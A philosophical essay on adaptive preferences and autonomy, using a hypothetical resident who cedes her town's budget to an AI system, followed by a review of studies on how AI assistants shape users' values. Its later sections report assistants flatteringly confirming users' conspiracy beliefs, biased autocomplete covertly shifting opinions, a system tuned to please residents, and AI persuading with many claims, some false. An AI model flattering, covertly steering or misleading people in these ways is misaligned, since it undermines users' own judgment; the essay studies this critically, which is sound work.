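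Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert therefore looks too strong. It works best for the fox who thinks the grapes are sour, but the fox has changed a belief about the grapes, which Elster would class as wishful thinking. Colburn could reply that the condition also covers judgments of value. If Mara thinks having a say is worthless, and realises she thinks so only because she can't have one, she has lost her grounds for thinking it. That seems right, but a mere liking doesn't need grounds, and many changes Elster would call habituation are changes in liking. Either these aren't adaptive preferences, or some adaptive preferences aren't covert.

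Either way, the person who knows and doesn't mind satisfies Colburn's condition. Karavolas goes further and argues that an adapted preference can be autonomous if the person endorses it on reflection, which raises the same difficulties as Frankfurt's and Christman's views. But Colburn and Christman disagree about someone who doesn't know but wouldn't mind if she did. Suppose Mara despises public meetings only because despising them makes losing them easier, and that if anyone told her this, she would cheerfully find another reason to stay at home. Her preference is already her own by Christman's test, but by Colburn's it isn't independent until she actually holds it for the other reason.

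### Two ways of losing interest in the meetings

When asked, Mara says that she would rather leave the budget to the system, but she doesn't say what she is comparing it with. She could mean the meetings as they are now, where people talk and nothing happens, or meetings that decide how the town spends its money. These are different comparisons in SHRUNKEN, and her answer fits at least two different histories.

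In one case, she used to attend meetings because speaking could change the budget. Once it no longer could, she lost that reason to go. She prefers an evening at home to a powerless meeting, but she still ranks meetings with real power above the system. Her preference for staying at home is plainly her own. None of her rankings has reversed, so she meets Elster's condition, and nothing is covert, since she can give the true explanation herself.

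She still wants a say, though, and is resigned to not having one, so this isn't a preference for having less influence. An official who cited her absence as evidence that residents approve of the new arrangement would be wrong about what she prefers, even if the official were right that the preference is her own.

In the other history, losing her say was painful, and over a year or two Mara came to think that having one had never been worth much. She now says that ordinary people arguing about drains was mostly vanity and that the town is better off without it. She ranks the system above even meetings with real power, reversing her old ranking. If she thinks this only because it hurts less, her preference is adaptive in Elster's sense and lacks independence in Colburn's. This Mara does prefer to have less influence, but her preference is poor evidence of the system's merits.

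A reversal alone doesn't establish the second history. Mara may have cared only about getting good budgets and learned over the years that the system's were just as good. She could then say what she had learned. Real people probably combine these histories, and someone who learned that the roads were fine might also have been relieved to learn it.

The easiest way to get evidence would be to ask Mara whether she would want the meetings back *if they decided the budget again*. She would say yes if she had only lost her reason to attend. If she had devalued having a say, she would probably say no, and she would have a motive to keep saying no for as long as the meetings remained powerless.

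Actually restoring the meetings' power would tell us little about why Mara stopped going. If she came back, her old reason for going might have returned, or she might have been released from an adaptive preference. Elster suggests that such a release could explain why American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where it was easier to get. Other explanations are that easy promotion raised their hopes too high, or that their expectations were reasonable. Reversibility helps Elster distinguish adaptation from learning, but not from a sensible response to a meeting that has become pointless, since both the adaptation and the sensible response would end when the meeting got its power back.

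Her behaviour elsewhere would be more informative. Suppose the school board in Mara's town still makes real decisions. If she lost interest in the budget meetings because they were powerless, she might well turn to the school board instead. If she now finds the school board a waste of time too, that looks more like the overshooting Elster describes, although she could also just be getting older. Her memory is also worth checking. If she says that the budget meetings always bored her, but her letters from those years are full of them, she has probably revised her memory to fit her current preferences.

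One could also tell Mara, "You stopped caring because you couldn't change anything." If she had lost her reason to go, she would readily agree. If she had devalued having a say, she should find it much harder to accept the remark without starting to change her opinion of the meetings. But Bovens notes that people may vehemently deny that a change of heart is sour grapes, even when it is. They would presumably deny it when it isn't, too, so an angry denial from Mara would be weak evidence either way.

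### The relief in DRIFT

In DRIFT, Mara's relief at no longer having to decide could have begun as an adaptation, if it helped her cope with losing her say. It could equally have been the ordinary pleasure of giving up a tiring job. The system then confirmed her relief. Elster holds that adaptation comes from within the person, so he could use it to explain how the change began, but not the part that came from the conversations.

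Colburn's condition applies to both parts, and an influence can count as covert under it even if nobody hid anything. If Mara took the system's agreement as a second opinion, its effect on her was covert, because she couldn't go on treating the agreement as support for her view once she knew the system had learned to say whatever residents liked to hear. But if the conversations merely soothed her, and would have soothed her just as well if she had known why, the explanation was never covert. People do enjoy flattery they recognise as flattery. Her contentment would then satisfy Colburn's condition, even though no reason had produced it.

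## The view that a sound process is not enough

In ARGUED, Mara's preference passes every test so far. She endorses it, its history wouldn't upset her, nothing bypassed her judgment, and she made up her mind while the town could still have kept its meetings. Some philosophers think a preference for subordination can pass all these tests and still fall short of autonomy. Many are feminists who want to explain what is wrong in cases like that of the Deferential Wife, who is glad to put her husband's wishes before her own. They disagree about what the wife lacks, and so about what Mara might lack.

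### Control over one's own life

Marina Oshana thinks the wife lacks power. Oshana treats autonomy as a condition of a person's whole life, and she requires more than a capacity for critical reflection. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) describes two of Oshana's further requirements. A person needs *regulative control*, which means she has an adequate range of options and can manage the key aspects of her life even if other people or institutions try to coerce her. She must also be *substantively independent*. Among other things, she needs enough resources to live on, and she must not have to fear serious reprisals for pursuing goals that powerful people around her don't share.

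Oshana's central example is a woman living under the Taliban who isn't allowed to support herself or travel without a male relative, and has no legal custody of her children. Oshana holds that the woman isn't autonomous even if she endorses all this, because her way of life depends on other people's permission. Oshana likewise says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

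A person's autonomy therefore doesn't depend on what she wants. Oshana says that a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison can be autonomous as long as he is out. By the same reasoning, Mara's wish to have less influence doesn't reduce her autonomy, although having less influence might. Oshana's theory is about a person's life as a whole, so it also leaves open whether the wish is Mara's own.

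Losing the meetings may not reduce Mara's autonomy much, even on this theory. She was one of many participants, and Oshana is concerned with power over matters that are fundamental to a person's own life. Mara still decides where she lives, what work she does and whom she sees. But equally good arguments could persuade her to leave those decisions to the system too. At some point she would no longer be autonomous by Oshana's standard, although she had agreed to every step.

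### Norms that a person fully endorses

Natalie Stoljar is more concerned with the norms a person lives by. The standard example, from Paul Benson, is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has plenty of friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look. She spends a great deal of time and money trying to get it, and has come to believe that her worth depends on her appearance. Benson used the example against Christman's early test, because the student has absorbed the norm so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had watched herself acquire it.

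Stoljar argues that such a person can endorse an oppressive norm completely and defend it with confidence. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett counts Stoljar among the philosophers who think that people like the Deferential Wife lack autonomy because their attitudes rest on false values, so they fail to respond to the reasons they really have.

This could apply to ARGUED, depending on which reasons persuaded Mara. If she concluded that people without a degree should not discuss public money, she accepted a false and demeaning norm, however carefully she checked the figures. But it is hard to find any such norm if she concluded that the system's budgets are good and that she would rather spend her evenings with her grandchildren.

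Garnett doubts that false values can explain a lack of autonomy. If autonomy is rule by the self, the Deferential Wife may well be autonomous, because deference can be part of her deepest self. If autonomy is something else, we need to know why having a false value is a failure to govern oneself and not just a mistake. For example, a man who overrates golf may waste his life even though nobody else controls it.

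*The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* raises the opposite difficulty: those who hold that autonomy doesn't require the ability to respond to reasons have to explain why being wrong about the facts matters so much more than having the wrong values. A lie about the town's debts would clearly undermine Mara's choice, so they need to explain why a mistaken view of the value of having a say wouldn't. They could reply that Mara would reject the lie by her own standards once she discovered it, whereas a critic who thinks she undervalues the meetings may have to use standards she doesn't share. This is a fair reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't help much with the student, whose standards are the problem.

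### Being fit to answer for oneself

By 1994 Benson had come to think that autonomy depends partly on a person's attitude to herself. He based his argument on the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband makes his wife believe that she is losing her mind. In Benson's version the husband is a doctor who sincerely regards his excitable, imaginative wife as hysterical. She trusts him, and medical opinion at the time supports him, so she has reason to conclude that she is incompetent. She can still reason well, and she doesn't resist what is happening to her. Benson thinks she lacks autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for her own conduct.

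Philosophers call this kind of theory *weakly substantive* because it restricts attitudes rather than choices. Mara could satisfy it in ARGUED if she decided the system is better at budgets but still thought of herself as someone whose opinion about the town deserves a hearing. She would fail if the arguments left her feeling unfit to have an opinion at all.

This distinction is harder to apply when an AI system really is better than Mara at budgeting. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett describes a person with a healthy sense of self-worth as believing that she is generally as capable as anyone else of forming true beliefs and making good decisions. She may check her evidence when someone disagrees with her, but she doesn't give up her view merely because they disagree. If the system has a much better record, though, Mara may be right to give up her view about the cost of new drains. Carolyn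 McLeod's theory allows for this because it requires self-trust to be *justified*, and people can overestimate their competence as well as underestimate it. But being worse at estimating the cost of drains gives Mara no reason to doubt that she can judge whether the town should spend its money on drains or on a library.

Stoljar objects that Benson's condition is too easy to meet. The student who worries about her looks may feel entirely competent to answer for her conduct, because she judges it by the norms of the fashion industry and thinks those norms are right.

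### Being ready to answer to others

Andrea Westlund argues that autonomy requires a disposition to respond to other people's criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One will listen to objections and reply to them, even though they don't convince her, while the other won't. Westlund holds that only the first governs herself. The Deferential Wife probably doesn't govern herself, because if we asked her to justify her way of life, she would only give her husband's reasons.

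Westlund calls this account formal because it doesn't require particular commitments or a particular way of defending them. Benson doubts that it is neutral, because anyone who holds herself answerable applies some norm to herself. Westlund agrees that answerability is normative in the sense that the autonomous person holds herself to an expectation. This concession seems compatible with a formal account, since a monk and an anarchist can meet the expectation equally well.

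The test is also practical. Suppose a visitor from the next town asks Mara why she gave up her say. In ARGUED she checked the reasons for herself, so she should be able to explain them and discuss the visitor's objections. Walsh, who builds on Westlund's account, says that always appealing to another person's conclusions or to religious dogma doesn't count as answering. Always appealing to the system's conclusions presumably wouldn't either. If Mara could answer the visitor now but in ten years could only repeat that the system knows best, she would no longer meet the condition, even if her preference hadn't changed.

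*Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (2022) recommends Westlund's approach when a person and her observers disagree about whether she is autonomous. Its advantage is that observers have to hear what Mara says before they decide. But someone who has fully accepted an oppressive norm may be very good at defending it. In *Answerability*, Stoljar concludes that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances.

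### Resistance to other people's wills

Garnett's own theory is that a person is autonomous to the extent that it is hard for others to subject her to their wills. On this view, legal rights, self-worth and critical reflection all contribute to autonomy because they make people harder to control. The theory gives a single explanation of why such different things seem to matter.

He defines subjection quite precisely. You are subject to my will when my desire for something leads you to try to bring it about, in one of two ways:

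- My desire affects your options, so that it would be unreasonable to expect you to refuse. I needn't intend this. A wife whose husband flies into violent rages when he doesn't get what he wants is subject to his will even if he hardly thinks about her.
- I get you to do it by some other means, such as changing what you want. In this case I must have intended you to do it.

Neither counts as subjection if you would endorse my influence once you learned about it, unless earlier subjection produced that endorsement. If you hire a hypnotist to stop you smoking, she subjects you to her will only if she also slips in something else, such as a desire to buy her book.

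The AI system in ARGUED persuaded Mara and now sets the budget, and either could count as subjecting her to a foreign will. Even if the system intended to change her mind, she would probably endorse being given accurate reasons on both sides, so the persuasion didn't subject her to a foreign will.

The budget is a harder case. If the system raises local taxes, Mara has to pay them, and under Garnett's first clause she could be subject to the system's will if it has desires, whether or not it intends anything about her. Whether it has desires depends on how much a desire requires. A program that applies a fixed formula to last year's figures doesn't want anything. A system that pursues a target, predicts where residents will object and changes its plans to get around them has something that works much like a desire, even if it feels nothing. That seems enough for Garnett's purposes, because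 residents who tried to resist would have something working against them. If a desire requires caring about the outcome, it is much less clear that any AI system has a will.

But the people behind the system do have wills. Garnett describes a man who inherits a slave and lets the slave do as he likes. The slave still lacks autonomy, because his master could start giving orders at any time. Similarly, if the council or the operator can change the system's targets and residents can't stop them, the residents are open to their control, even in ARGUED, where nobody has abused that power.

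If nobody could redirect the system and it had no will of its own, Mara would have fewer options, but nobody would be ruling her. Garnett would call this a loss of freedom, not autonomy. Joseph Raz, who uses "autonomy" more broadly, imagines a woman pursued by a wild animal on a desert island and says she lacks autonomy because she has no real options. The animal wants to eat her, but she isn't trying to be eaten, so on Garnett's definition it doesn't subject her to its will.

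### The case for neutrality

Proceduralists accept that autonomous people may choose subordination, as when a monk vows obedience or a soldier enlists. Gerald Dworkin wrote that the autonomous person "can be a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner" (quoted in Freyenhagen 2017, *Autonomy's Substance*).

A less comfortable example, from Uma Narayan, is the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and are expected to wear the veil in public. They recognise that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes, and would count an adult's choice as autonomous unless she is seriously impaired or someone has coerced her outright.

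These examples count most heavily against theories that rule out particular values. To decide whether a monk is autonomous, Stoljar might first have to decide whether the monk's beliefs about obedience are true. Benson and Westlund can count him as autonomous if he regards himself as fit to answer for his vows and is willing to discuss them. For Oshana, much depends on whether the monk can leave the monastery without being ruined.

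Proceduralists also fear that substantive theories invite interference. Oshana has written that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to protect a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct. Christman worries that if autonomy determines whose interests and opinions count in a democracy, a demanding theory could exclude people because they reject its ideal. For example, officials might decide that Mara's preference isn't autonomous, restore the meetings over her objections, and disregard what she said there about abolishing them.

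*Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries 2025) addresses the charge of paternalism, which critics often direct at Oshana in particular. A defender can say that describing someone as lacking autonomy doesn't give anyone permission to interfere with her. Garnett, for instance, offers an ideal of a good life but takes no position on whether the state should promote it. *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020) examines the further charge that these theories disrespect oppressed people. This charge seems weaker against Oshana than against Stoljar, because telling a woman that she has very little power doesn't insult her, but she may well feel insulted if told that her considered values aren't really autonomous.

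### Values inside the neutral theories

Freyenhagen argues that no theory of autonomy can avoid norms altogether. Dworkin excludes manipulation, but calling an influence manipulative already involves a normative judgment. Christman excludes manifest inconsistency, but consistency is also a norm, and a contestable one. Someone who really ought both to look after his sick mother and to join the resistance isn't reasoning badly just because he accepts both duties.

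He therefore replaces the usual contrast, between neutral and substantive theories, with a contrast between theories that restrict choices directly and those that restrict them only indirectly. Under a direct theory, nobody can autonomously choose certain things, or choose them for certain reasons. An indirect theory, like Benson's, specifies the abilities or attitudes a person needs, but she can use them to choose anything. This makes weakly substantive theories a natural middle position, since they openly include some values but are compatible with a monk being autonomous.

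But Freyenhagen goes further than defending that middle position. He is concerned with autonomy as the threshold at which adults receive full liberal rights, and he thinks even direct restrictions are legitimate if reasonable people could accept them after free and extended discussion. He points out that liberal states already refuse to enforce some agreements. They don't recognise contracts for slavery, some of them cap interest rates, and Germany's constitution voids agreements that restrict the right to form a union. He argues that some of these rules are best understood as limits on what a person can autonomously choose, because the agreements would damage her ability to function as a free and equal citizen.

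On this approach, a town could agree that nobody can sign away her political voice for good. It would be harder for the town to agree that nobody can leave one budget to a machine, since reasonable people already let central banks set interest rates. Freyenhagen concedes that laws of this kind often have more than one possible justification. A state might refuse to enforce Mara's surrender to protect other residents, or because it values equality, while accepting that the preference is her own.

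### Choosing to have no say

Suppose that in ARGUED Mara goes much further and concludes, after the same careful thought, that she wants no influence over any public decision. Friedman, writing about women who stay in abusive marriages, observes that autonomy isn't the only value and that a person may rank her future autonomy below other things she cares about. Mara could rank hers below her family, her faith or a quiet life.

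Garnett offers the most convincing account of such choices. He thinks someone can autonomously choose a deferential life, but that the life itself is still less autonomous. His example in *The Autonomous Life* is a Western woman who freely decides to marry a Saudi man and move to his country, where women have fewer legal protections. We should respect her choice, but she will have less power to resist other people's wills there. In the same way, Mara's wish to have no influence can be fully her own even though fulfilling it would leave her with less control over her life. Her acceptance then counts in favour of the arrangement, but it doesn't restore the control she has lost.

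This also removes some of the disagreement between Oshana and Christman. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that autonomy has several dimensions, including the skills to govern oneself, the opportunity to make and carry out important decisions, and a view of oneself as having the authority to do so. In ARGUED, Mara has the skills and probably regards herself as having the authority, but she has given up some of the opportunity. Oshana and Christman could both accept that description and still disagree about whether to call her autonomous.

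Stoljar might not be satisfied, because a false norm could have shaped the original choice. How Mara treats the system afterwards also matters. Garnett defines *practical deference* as a disposition to treat someone else's desires as weighty reasons for action whatever those desires are, and distinguishes this from deferring to experts. If Mara accepts the budget because the system's budgets have usually been good, she is relying on an expert, and a run of bad budgets would give her a reason to stop. If she would accept any budget only because the system produced it, she would be closer to the Deferential Wife.

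### Whether she can take it back

Suppose residents of one town vote every year on whether to bring the meetings back, while in another town the decision is permanent. Mill thought that nobody could freely sell himself into slavery or enter other irrevocable contracts. But on a procedural theory, a permanent surrender can be as much a person's own as a temporary one, provided she understood that it was permanent.

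Mara would need different reasons to make the change permanent, though. The fact that the system sets good budgets is a reason to let it set them, but not to stop the town from ever changing its mind. She might have such a reason if she feared that an angry crowd would bring the meetings back after one bad year, much as a smoker gives her cigarettes to a friend because she knows she will want them later. ARGUED as first described includes reasons for letting the meetings go but none for making their loss permanent. If the system's developers had quietly made it permanent, Mara's careful thinking would support the loss of the meetings but not its permanence.

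Permanence also changes what we can learn from Mara's later acceptance. Walsh assesses a choice when a person makes it, while she maintains it, and as it extends into her future, and allows that deference can be autonomous at some of these times but not others. In the town with a yearly vote, Mara can reconsider and act on her conclusion, so her decision to leave the system in place is evidence of what she thinks now. In the other town, she can also reconsider, and may be willing to answer the visitor's objections, but the system will stay whatever she decides, so her silence in the tenth year is poor evidence that she still accepts it.

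Westlund's *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* supports the same distinction. It argues that a person can share authority over her choices with others, but that her power to do so depends partly on their recognising that she has equal basic authority. A town that lets residents withdraw their consent continues to recognise that authority. On Garnett's theory, the power to withdraw consent also protects residents directly, because it makes the system harder for whoever controls it to use against them.

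This requires the vote to be more than a formality. After ten years, the clerk who knew how to draw up a budget may have retired, and nobody else may understand the accounts. Residents could then vote to bring the meetings back and still have to ask the system what the town can afford.

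## What studies show about how AI systems shape values and choices

We know how Mara became content because that is part of her story. With real people we need evidence, and the kind we need depends on the theory. For Frankfurt, it is evidence of what a person now thinks of her preference; for Christman, of how she would react to the preference's history; and for Mele, of whether that history bypassed her judgment. Researchers have collected a little evidence of each kind, though rarely with these theories in mind.

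### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

The largest of these studies is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used language models to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

On their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her toward any of these conditions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is scrubland, pressure him without his noticing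 to rank economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for him that doesn't reflect what he thinks.

The definition is close to a procedural theory of authenticity, since it doesn't specify which values people should have. It also doesn't depend on how much power they have. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. Oshana would deny this. Mara therefore wouldn't be disempowered in this sense by losing her say over the budget.

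They don't treat deference as disempowering in itself either, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her, or act on it. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars wouldn't count for someone who has GPS. If Mara could no longer read a set of accounts, that might count, because she would find it hard to tell whether a budget served her values.

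A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For instance, they counted potential for a distorted value judgment when a user handed moral questions over to the assistant. They called a case *actualized* only when the conversation contained evidence that the harm had happened, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

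The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In the summary's chart, the rate for law and government, the category closest to Mara's budget, is about 3%.

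These figures are rates per conversation, not per person. The researchers couldn't link one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell how many people had ever had a severe one, or what happens to someone who has hundreds of mild ones. That matters for DRIFT, where the system says nothing outrageous but agrees with Mara a little too readily for years. Rated individually, most of her conversations would probably count as mild, a level the researchers found in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations, depending on the kind of distortion.

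The classification is also fairly rough. The main classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. One category, meant for users who treat the assistant as an authority over them, also included users who made the assistant call *them* "Master". The results cover one company's product, and the researchers expect the rates to differ for other products.

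### What regret shows

The researchers detected actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They detected no actualized distortion of value judgments. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who later regret following the assistant's advice may never tell it.

In one group of about fifty cases, people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately. The researchers' summary includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "like playing someone else's game", but a language model wrote the summary, and its quotations are illustrative, not verbatim.

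This closely resembles alienation in Christman's sense, but these people may have objected mainly to how things turned out, not to how the messages came about. Many of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a person whose message had won her partner back might have been happy to call it her own.

People who had taken on false beliefs reacted differently. Most of those who adopted a conspiracy theory that the assistant had confirmed kept believing it, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. They weren't alienated from their beliefs, but they also hadn't learned how they came to hold them. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement, in which users voiced a suspicion, the assistant confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. Christman would want to know how they'd feel after learning that the assistant had agreed with them too easily, which a transcript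 can't show.

The count of zero distorted value judgments is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the person recognised it within the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose values had shifted and who was content with the new ones, so we would expect a count of zero whether such shifts never happen or always leave people content. For Frankfurt this isn't a defect, because a wholehearted person has lost nothing that anyone could have detected.

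### Approval and asking

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Where the distortion was actualized, the ratings were above average for beliefs but well below it for value judgments and actions. (This sample evidently did contain some actualized value judgments.)

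The high and low ratings come from different conversations, and nobody followed the same users from one to the other, so the ratings don't show that people like these conversations at first and turn against them later. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and each rating covers the whole conversation, so we don't know whether those who gave ratings would have liked a less compliant answer just as much. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

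Even taken at face value, a thumbs up is weak evidence of endorsement. Frankfurt's test is whether a person is satisfied to be moved by a desire, not whether she enjoyed a conversation about it. Christman requires an attitude that stays stable across occasions, which a single click can't show.

The ratings also matter if developers train systems on them, as happened in DRIFT. In a limited check, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used a *preference model*, which scores answers during training, to choose among Claude's responses. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't raise the rate of disempowering ones much, as the raw ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't lower the rate much either.

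The users actively sought Claude's judgment, asking "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic concludes that people are voluntarily ceding their agency and that Claude is going along with it. This could matter on Mele's theory, which doesn't count a value as compelled if the person arranged the bypassing herself. But someone who asks whether her partner is manipulating her has arranged only to get an opinion, not to be agreed with regardless of the truth. A user who tells the assistant to think for him comes much closer to arranging the bypassing, though even he presumably expects the assistant to think well.

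### Writing with an opinionated assistant

We need experiments to show whether a conversation changed anyone's mind. Observational data can't show this, because people who seek agreement may already be forming a view. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short online post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

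People using the assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

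Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant's help. Of those who had written unaided, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The shift was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it followed a single task that took most people a few minutes.

Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them. When it argued against a participant's own view, 30% saw that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% when it argued for their view. Only about a fifth of those who disagreed with the assistant thought it had affected their argument, compared with about a third of those who agreed with it.

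Jakesch and colleagues think the influence was at least partly unconscious. People's posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas if good arguments had persuaded them, the posts should have moved toward that view as the arguments accumulated. One explanation they offer is that people infer their opinions partly from their behaviour. A person who has written that social media brings people together would conclude that she believes it.

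If that is right, the assistant partly bypassed her judgment, since she took her own sentence as evidence that she held a view she had never really assessed. But the researchers can't confirm the mechanism. The survey came soon after the writing, so participants may just have had more points on one side fresh in their minds.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes in more detail how this could happen. Writers who accept a suggestion adapt it to their own tone and experience, so the assistant's framing becomes part of their own reasoning. The study doesn't establish cause and effect, and it concerns assistants that offer slanted suggestions. Still, it is consistent with a comment by Mor Naaman, one of Jakesch's co-authors, in AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023). He said that co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

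This is a difficulty for theories that rely on a person's ability to answer for her views. Westlund would ask her to answer for this one, and she could do so in her own words, with examples from her own life. Her answer would give a critic no reason to suspect that the view began as a suggestion.

### When people learn about the influence

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) came close to applying Christman's test to real people. In two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved toward the position of a biased writing assistant, and again most people were unaware of its bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a Science News article covering the study's publication in March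 2026.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both methods can protect people against misinformation.

These participants learned about the influence and kept the attitude, but they may not pass Christman's test, because they may never have realized that the influence had affected them. If most people don't notice an assistant's effect on them, they can believe it was biased and still assume it affected only other people.

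The researchers couldn't have corrected this assumption for any particular person, because they measured a difference between groups. The assistant presumably changed some people's answers, but nobody can say whose. A participant who asked whether her own opinion came from the assistant could get only a probability. Christman wants her to reflect on an adequate description of how her attitude developed, but no one has one to give her.

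The results also bear on Colburn's idea of a covert explanation, one that could no longer explain a person's attitude if the person knew about it. The influence was hidden from most people, but that isn't enough to make it covert in his sense. Some may have found other reasons for the attitude once they heard about the bias. Others may not have believed that the bias applied to them, and so remained unaware that it explained their attitude. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the average attitude would stay the same in both cases.

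The most telling result for Mele's theory is reported in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*: the suggestions changed people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. If the arguments were about equally good, the extra effect came from having helped to write them, which has nothing to do with their merits. The failure of the debriefing doesn't show that the new attitudes were unsheddable, though, because people who don't drop an opinion within minutes of hearing about a bias might well drop it after a week of thought.

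In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, learned which products had been sponsored, and could then keep the book or take a cash bonus instead. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in one condition, which could easily be chance, and by 3.2 points in another. So most people who learned that advertising might have affected their choice still kept the book.

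In this study, each participant could connect the news with something she had just done, and she lost only the book by giving it up. But Christman's conditions are meant for basic values, which matter much more than the choice of a book. A reader who likes the look of a novel has a reason to keep it regardless of who paid to promote it.

Warnings sometimes make AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of views that most economists reject. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the political party they opposed, and this made it less persuasive. This warning may have worked, when a warning about a writing assistant's bias had not, because it linked the AI to a political opponent. People in a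 debate also know that someone is trying to change their mind, and can resist.

It isn't clear that the warning improved these participants' judgement. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, and the warning gave people no reason to think any particular claim was false. Many of Mara's neighbours might reject the budget system if they heard that the other party's donors had paid for it, but not mind if they heard only that it had been tuned to please them. Their reactions would then be at least as much evidence of their party loyalties as of whether their preferences were their own.

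### AI systems against expert persuaders

In ARGUED, the system changes Mara's mind by giving her reasons. The large experiments closest to this case are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four studies, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked with either an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

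Some of the human persuaders had advanced through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift each group produced, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | How much more AI systems produced (points) |
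|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans. The researchers then gave the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

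The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, among both humans and AI systems.

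Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a given person finds convincing, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Mele's theory could treat these differently. In the first two cases people are at least responding to the content of the claims, while in the third they are responding to the number of claims. Someone who realised she had been persuaded in the third way might well lose confidence in her new opinion, which would make the explanation of that opinion covert in Colburn's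 sense.

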